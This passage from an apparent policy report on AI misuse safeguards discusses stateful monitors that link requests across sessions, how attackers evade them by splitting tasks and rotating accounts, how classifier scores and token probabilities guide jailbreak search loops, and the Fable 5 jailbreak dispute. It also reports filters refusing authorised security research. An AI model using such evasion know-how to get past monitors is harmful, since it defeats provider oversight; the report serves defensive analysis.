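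Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped the assumption that one account holds all the evidence. They cite a campaign from 2025 in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and split the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic discovered it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The researchers wanted a monitor that could do this while an attack was still going on. It handles each request in four steps:

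1. A small language model rates the request from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks.
2. A program computes the request's embedding $e_t$ and finds the cluster of earlier requests whose centre $c_j$ matches it best, $j^* = \arg\max_j\, \langle e_t, c_j\rangle$. If the match is poor, the program starts a new cluster.
3. The program adds the request to the cluster's record, removes duplicates and sorts the entries by suspicion.
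4. If the request itself looks suspicious enough, or the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related transcripts together. It then allows or refuses the request.

The clusters keep the monitor fast because it compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of every earlier transcript. Most requests also never reach the last step. The delay was close to a standard monitor's for about 99% of requests, and the rest had to wait for the second model.

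In the tests, a weaker model split each cybersecurity exercise across separate GPT-5.2 sessions, so no session received the whole task. A standard monitor, which checked each session by itself, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. The researchers then hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
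|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better than the standard monitor in every comparison, but it performed worse with more background traffic. To catch about 85% of attacks, it had to refuse roughly 3% of harmless conversations with the lighter traffic and 4.30% with the heavier. The paper also reports that the stateful monitor's lead narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. A real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, so even the results in the lower half of the table are likely optimistic.

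At the setting that caught 85% of attacks, the paper's measure of time to detection was 25.4 harmful turns, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3%. A missed attack counts at its full length in this measure, so part of the improvement comes from catching more attacks rather than detecting them sooner.

False alarms are the main obstacle to using such a monitor to refuse requests automatically. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, a service with 10 million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse 147,000 of them. Anthropic's latest single-exchange classifiers refuse about 0.05% of queries. The comparison is a little unfair to the monitor, because the experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model, for all its judgements and treated even hacking training exercises as forbidden. A better judge would probably make fewer mistakes. Until then, staff could still use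 the flags to choose what to review.

For two months, six people with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters tried to defeat it. They made over 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names, and the researchers revised the design in response to the weaknesses this exposed. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, which it was not built to catch, because the testers reused variants of an attack under different names. Flags became more frequent as related activity built up across sessions, but within a single conversation they stopped increasing after the first few thousand tokens.

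That result matters most for refinement loops, since a program that rewrites its best candidates repeats itself at least as much as a person does. But *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (November 2026) found that although clustering greatly reduced the success of unmodified iterative attacks, attackers who adapted to it could still succeed. The defences it tested used general-purpose models, so classifiers trained for this task might work better.

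### The race between success and detection

A monitor doesn't have to catch every request, only to catch the search before it succeeds. Suppose each request has a chance $p$ of succeeding and, independently, a chance $d$ of getting the account banned. Nothing is settled until a request does at least one of these, which any given request does with probability $p + d - pd$. The chance that success comes no later than the ban is therefore

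$$s = \frac{p}{p + d - pd}$$

A tie counts as a success because the attacker keeps the answer even if the provider bans the account. If $p$ is 0.0001 and $d$ is 0.01, $s$ is about 1%, so a search from a single account almost always fails.

An attacker who can open new accounts can keep trying. Over $m$ fresh accounts, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-s)^m$, which is 9.5% for 10 accounts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. On average, the attacker loses about $d/p$ accounts before succeeding, or 100 in this example. The attacker needs an average of $1/p$ requests, or 10,000, the same as without a monitor.

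The monitor's effect on the attacker's budget thus depends on the price of an account. At one cent per request, the 10,000 requests cost $100. The lost accounts add $100 if a replacement costs $1, and $10,000 if it costs $100. Identity checks therefore make monitoring more effective by raising the price of a replacement. Better filters help too, because they lower $p$. If a filter cut $p$ to a tenth and the monitor's $d$ rose tenfold, the average number of lost accounts would rise from 100 to 10,000.

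Neither probability stays constant in practice. The attacker keeps the loop's record of past attempts on their own machine, so a ban doesn't erase it, and $p$ may rise from one account to the next. The provider also learns, and if it can raise $d$ to 0.1 by connecting new accounts to banned ones, the chance of success over 100 accounts falls from 63% to 9.5%.

A provider can measure how much time, as well as money, an attacker needs to get an account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might do this. The developer's main group of testers attacks the safeguards and never loses access. Each time the monitor would have banned them, the developer tells them so and adds a penalty to their recorded time. The penalty is the time a separate group needs to get a replacement account. If a replacement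 took two hours, the 100 bans in the example would add 200 hours, or five working weeks.

Detection is still useful after a search succeeds. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours, so a jailbreak that took weeks to find might last a day.

### What providers report about coordinated accounts

The best public figures concern companies that were copying a model, not searching for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data for their own models from more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which made Claude the scorer in DeepSeek's training.

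The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which is not much for a business customer. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as many honest customers do. It stood out because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic also linked accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing, internet addresses and other metadata.

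Bans alone did not stop these campaigns, because the operators replaced each banned account with a new one. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. For an operator of that size, the 100 accounts lost in the race above would be half a percent of the total. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on the types of account that such networks exploited most, including those for education, security research and start-ups.

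OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes a similar case, in which an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models had begun by early July.

These cases show that providers can find large coordinated operations, but a jailbreak search might need only a few thousand requests and would be much harder to notice. Nobody outside the providers knows how many operations they missed. An attacker can also spread requests across providers, so that each has only part of the evidence. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the Chinese companies used several providers at once, along with resellers that obscure information about the user. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and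 the authorities. This helps, but it also sends information about customers to more places.

### Privacy and mistaken links

Stateful monitoring has to keep some information about past requests, whereas a stateless classifier can discard each request after classifying it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and unreleased products, and a store of such requests could leak, or someone could demand access to it. The design that clusters requests across accounts intrudes further on privacy, because a model reads several users' transcripts together to decide about one of them.

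Storage costs little. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that keeping 100 hours of encoded pictures would cost at most 14 cents a month per user, even for someone who sent 1,800 a minute. They also warned that keeping queries longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Keeping only the encodings reduces those risks, and a provider could keep full text only for requests that looked suspicious. But the encodings still carry information about what a person asked, and a reviewer can't fairly assess a flag without reading the text behind it.

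Deleting records sooner protects users but also helps patient attackers. Chen and colleagues calculate that running their most effective attack from one account without triggering a detection would take more than a year if the provider kept queries for 100 hours, but about four days if it kept them for one hour. A provider that promises certain customers not to store their requests loses most of this protection for those accounts.

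Another way to limit exposure is to let staff see patterns instead of conversations. Anthropic's Clio groups millions of conversation snippets and can reveal coordinated abuse, but Brown and colleagues (2025) note that its developers published no figures on how well it detects misuse.

Linking accounts creates another risk for honest users, because the number of possible mistakes grows with the square of the number of accounts. A service with $n$ accounts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. A test that wrongly links one pair in a billion would produce about 50,000 false links at that size, compared with about 500 for a service with 1 million accounts.

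Real signals are also less reliable than that. Colleagues share a company card, students share a campus network and an assignment, and everyone who buys access through the same reseller may appear to come from one place. The network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed the laboratories' requests with requests from unrelated customers, so banning the whole network would have cut off those customers too.

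A provider can limit the harm by requiring several independent signals before it links accounts, and by making its first response easy to reverse. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, and only then a ban. A person reviews the worst cases before the developer reports anyone to the authorities.

Outsiders can rarely check the links. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* connects two groups of accounts partly because they shared the same post on X within a few hours of each other, and describes them as "likely" part of one operation. The company also blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign to extract its models' reasoning, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Providers have a reason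 to withhold such details, since attackers could use them to avoid detection, but a customer banned because of a mistaken link to strangers needs the same details to contest the ban.

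## What the interface reveals and who gets access

Every response a provider sends can help an attacker as well as an honest customer. For example, an explanation that lets a developer fix a blocked request can also be used by a refinement loop to revise its next attempt.

### What a response gives away

Some APIs report token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. Suppose a tester wants to know whether rewording a complaint has raised the chance that the shop's chatbot begins its answer with "Yes" from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the API reports the probability of that word, one request for each version is enough. If it returns only text, the tester has to count answers, and the number needed for each version is about

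$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

or roughly 23,500. The two constants allow a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing this one. Token probabilities therefore give partial credit for answers the model never wrote. They also have honest uses. Developers use them to judge how sure a model is, and OpenAI's red-teamers used a judge's probability of "yes" as their reward.

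A classifier's score helps a search in a similar way. Say the shop's filter blocks messages that score above 50, and three versions of a message score 95, 80 and 55. An attacker who sees the scores knows to revise the third version next, but the verdicts alone would show only that all three failed. However, a children's website and a hospital need different thresholds, and can't set them without scores. A provider could offer a general-purpose classifier that returns scores, and return only verdicts from the classifier that guards its own model.

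A detailed refusal reason identifies the part of the text that the loop needs to change. As a compromise, a blocked API request in OpenAI's security programme may return the error "cyber_policy", which gives the subject but not the passage. A developer whose 40-page manual triggers the error therefore still has to guess which page is responsible.

Even a bare verdict can reveal something about the material being checked. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* explains that if a filter interrupts a model while it reviews a program, the program may contain an exploitable flaw. Defenders can use this signal to find security problems, and presumably attackers can too.

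Instant verdicts matter most to loops that build on earlier attempts. If each verdict took a day, 30 rounds of refinement would take a month, but an attacker who sent 1,000 independent attempts at once would have all the results the next day. Providers can rarely impose such a delay, because the answer itself shows whether an attempt worked. They can delay a ban so that the attacker can't tell which request caused it, but the attacker can keep using the account in the meantime.

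A provider can also answer with a weaker model instead of refusing. Claude Fable 5 does this when its classifiers block a request, and it notifies the user. A silent switch might cause an attacker's judge to count the weaker model's answers as successes, but it would mislead honest users too. In tests reported in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, weaker Opus models completed some tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards, which probably lowered Fable's scores. A researcher who didn't know about the switch would attribute the other model's mistakes to Fable. Users also object to limits that are hard to find. According to Fortune (2026), researchers and developers were criticising limits disclosed in one paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card within hours of the model's release.

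When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from editing Claude's earlier context in a conversation while preserving the transcript of its earlier thinking. Anthropic did this to stop a known method of extracting that thinking to train other models, so the change is not evidence about jailbreak searches. It does show that such restrictions can affect honest developers, because a small number of customers will have to alter their software. Existing accounts keep the old behaviour until future models arrive, so those customers don't have to make changes yet, but anyone who already has an account can still use the extraction method.

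### Rate limits and identity checks

If a search needs $N$ requests and the provider allows $r$ per account per day, an attacker with $m$ accounts needs $N/(rm)$ days. At a limit of 1,000 a day, a search of 10,000 requests takes ten days with one account, or half a day with 20. A much lower limit would cut off ordinary businesses, whose chatbots may answer thousands of customers a day.

A limit on suspicious requests is more useful. If the provider allows 20 flagged requests a day and its filter flags every attempt, the same 10,000-attempt search takes 500 days from one account and 25 days from 20 accounts. Few honest users outside security and biology would reach that limit. OpenAI warns customers that it may block, slow or reroute requests that look like cyber abuse, or temporarily limit access.

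Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using its newest models through the API. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* expected the check to involve a government photo ID from a permitted country and to tie each developer to one organisation. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check covers the organisation, not each user. An honest employee's ID is therefore weak evidence of who is using the company's API key a month later.

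Large operators seem able to absorb these costs. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

### Verified access

A provider can block more requests from the public if it gives vetted professionals separate access. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It gave access only to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the aim as giving these organisations time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

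Anthropic and OpenAI now run tiered programmes for security work. The table combines the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, with those of OpenAI's Daybreak, set out in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and on its help page.

| Tier | Main uses | Who it serves | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | individuals and organisations | identity check; decision in about two days |
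| Anthropic, Red Team Access | authorised break-in tests, exploit development | organisations | up to 75 users; background checks; target of two weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | authorised tests of critical infrastructure | organisations | up to 25 users; review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | finding vulnerabilities, code review, incident response | individuals and organisations | identity check; hardware security key for individuals |
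| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | advanced vulnerability research, testing exploits | chiefly organisations | separate approval |

The tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced work, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Nearly all the refusals on these requests therefore came from the model's training, not the filters. OpenAI designed the test to measure this difference, so the gap is probably much smaller for everyday defensive work.

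Approved accounts are attractive targets for theft. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys every seven days, and it will stop accepting long-lived keys from December 15, 2026. Providers can also make mistakes in verification. OpenAI removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access and invited them to reapply after finding a technical fault in its checks. OpenAI says Daybreak now serves thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations, and someone could misuse or steal any of their accounts.

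Biology has similar programmes. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI invites vetted organisations to describe themselves and their planned work. OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, to qualified customers. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos 5.1, developed with the US government.

Everyone else gets the weaker model more often. Fable 5.1 still sends requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and research-level biology to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut biology-related switches by about 85%, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. In cybersecurity, Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions than under Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from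 Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, rather than from a more accurate classifier.

### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for Glasswing partners. According to Claims Journal (2026), outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak. Soon after the launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak.

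The crisis arose from a different finding by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

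Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also find them, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

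These results come from the company whose product was at stake, and the directive gave no detailed reasons to weigh against them. Still, they are for specific, named models, and Amazon and the government had the same report. The results make it hard to believe that this technique gave anyone a new ability, though the government may also have been worried about what a broader version could do.

On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

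Anthropic's fix was a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. That figure covers the technique in Amazon's report, whereas a refinement loop would search for variants. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

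The speed of such repairs matters a great deal against a search that can start again. If a search takes $F$ days on average to find a working jailbreak and the provider takes $D$ days to notice and fix it, the attacker has a working one for a share

$$\frac{D}{F+D}$$

of the time. Fable 5 came back 19 days after the directive. With a search that takes six days, a 19-day repair leaves the attacker with a working jailbreak 76% of the time, and a one-day repair 14%. A fix that stops only the exact text will do less than this, because the attacker can start the next search from the old jailbreak and finish sooner.

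The provider also has to notice the jailbreak, so Anthropic at first required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, which some customers disliked. With Fable 5.1, it let eligible business customers go back to zero data retention until it finishes a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Under that system, the customer rather than Anthropic does any human review by default.

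### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of any agreed way to rate a jailbreak. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Anthropic adds up scores for four qualities:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
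- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may not lower the total, but they may raise it, for instance if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last.

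Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, when it became public, would have rated highly, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for a single case, but if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, every jailbreak of the better-guarded model rates as less severe, even though the world has become more dangerous.

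The draft may also give too little weight to automated search. Anthropic's outline gives a low score for ease if a jailbreak needs skilled prompting and many retries, and the detailed draft gives zero for discoverability if finding the technique takes months of specialist work. A refinement loop can supply the retries for a few dollars and may shorten the search. Assessors should therefore score the effort a jailbreak takes when the attacker uses automation.

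The scale probably would not have prevented the June dispute either. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding gave no capability gain and would rate CJS-0, yet the government treated it as grounds for an export control. The two sides disagreed about the facts that go into the score, so an outside body would need to do the scoring. The scale has already affected how Anthropic reports its tests. For Fable 5.1, it announced no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak", which does not rule out serious jailbreaks below that level.

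### Moving to another model

The main objection to these restrictions is that attackers will go elsewhere. They can use a provider with weaker safeguards, or download an open-weight model and run it unmonitored. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are already pushing security companies to use several models at once and to run open-weight models on their own machines. If companies with contracts and reputations find this worthwhile, criminals can do it too.

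The usual reply is that the strongest capabilities are still behind APIs. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 vulnerabilities in one popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker extra privileges. It also used the model to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that work together. OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, after tests showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It now offers the version of Astra with fewer refusals only under Daybreak Red.

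Which side is right depends on the task. Suppose a guarded model can find 100 flaws in a program and the best freely available model can find 70 of them. Blocking all 100 keeps only 30 from an attacker willing to switch models, and it inconveniences every defender who wanted help with the other 70. This is roughly why Anthropic aims to block only what it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. In the Fable 5 tests, the guarded model had no advantage over widely available ones.

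The difference also shrinks with time. The Center for AI Safety reports that by early July the Chinese security company 360 had announced a tool it said was equal to Mythos, although an announcement is weak evidence of equal ability. Restrictions on the strongest models are therefore best seen as a way of delaying attackers, which helps only if defenders use the time to fix the flaws. This is a good reason to give defenders early access and to make models harder to copy.

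Displacement also affects the two roles in a loop differently. An attacker can easily replace a closed proposer with an open one, but one who wants the abilities of a particular closed model still has to send it the candidates, and its provider can see them.

### Independent researchers

People who test safeguards professionally send much the same requests as people who want to defeat them. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on ChatGPT's and Claude's filters, describes refusals even when a researcher has the software owner's permission, which the filter can't detect. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to block red teaming and bug-bounty work, among other activities, until the company had better ways to identify trustworthy users.

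Verified access helps employees of established firms most. An individual can get only Anthropic's lowest tier, which covers bug-bounty hunting but not offensive tool development. Red Team Access is open only to organisations, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show at least a year of registration, two certified testers and recent client work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check for individuals who apply to OpenAI. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, so even a skilled independent researcher there may be unable to get access.

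These programmes let people use a model with reduced safeguards to test other software, so they don't cover jailbreak research, which needs the ordinary safeguards switched on. A jailbreak researcher may send thousands of forbidden requests from one account, which is the pattern that monitoring is meant to catch. They can report a finding through HackerOne, but the provider may ban their account before they have one to report.

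Providers could register these researchers and give them accounts with normal safeguards, a fixed query budget and a human reviewer in place of automatic bans. They would still see every request. Researchers have one more reason to want clear terms after the June episode, in which a report of a narrow flaw ended with a model going offline for all its users.
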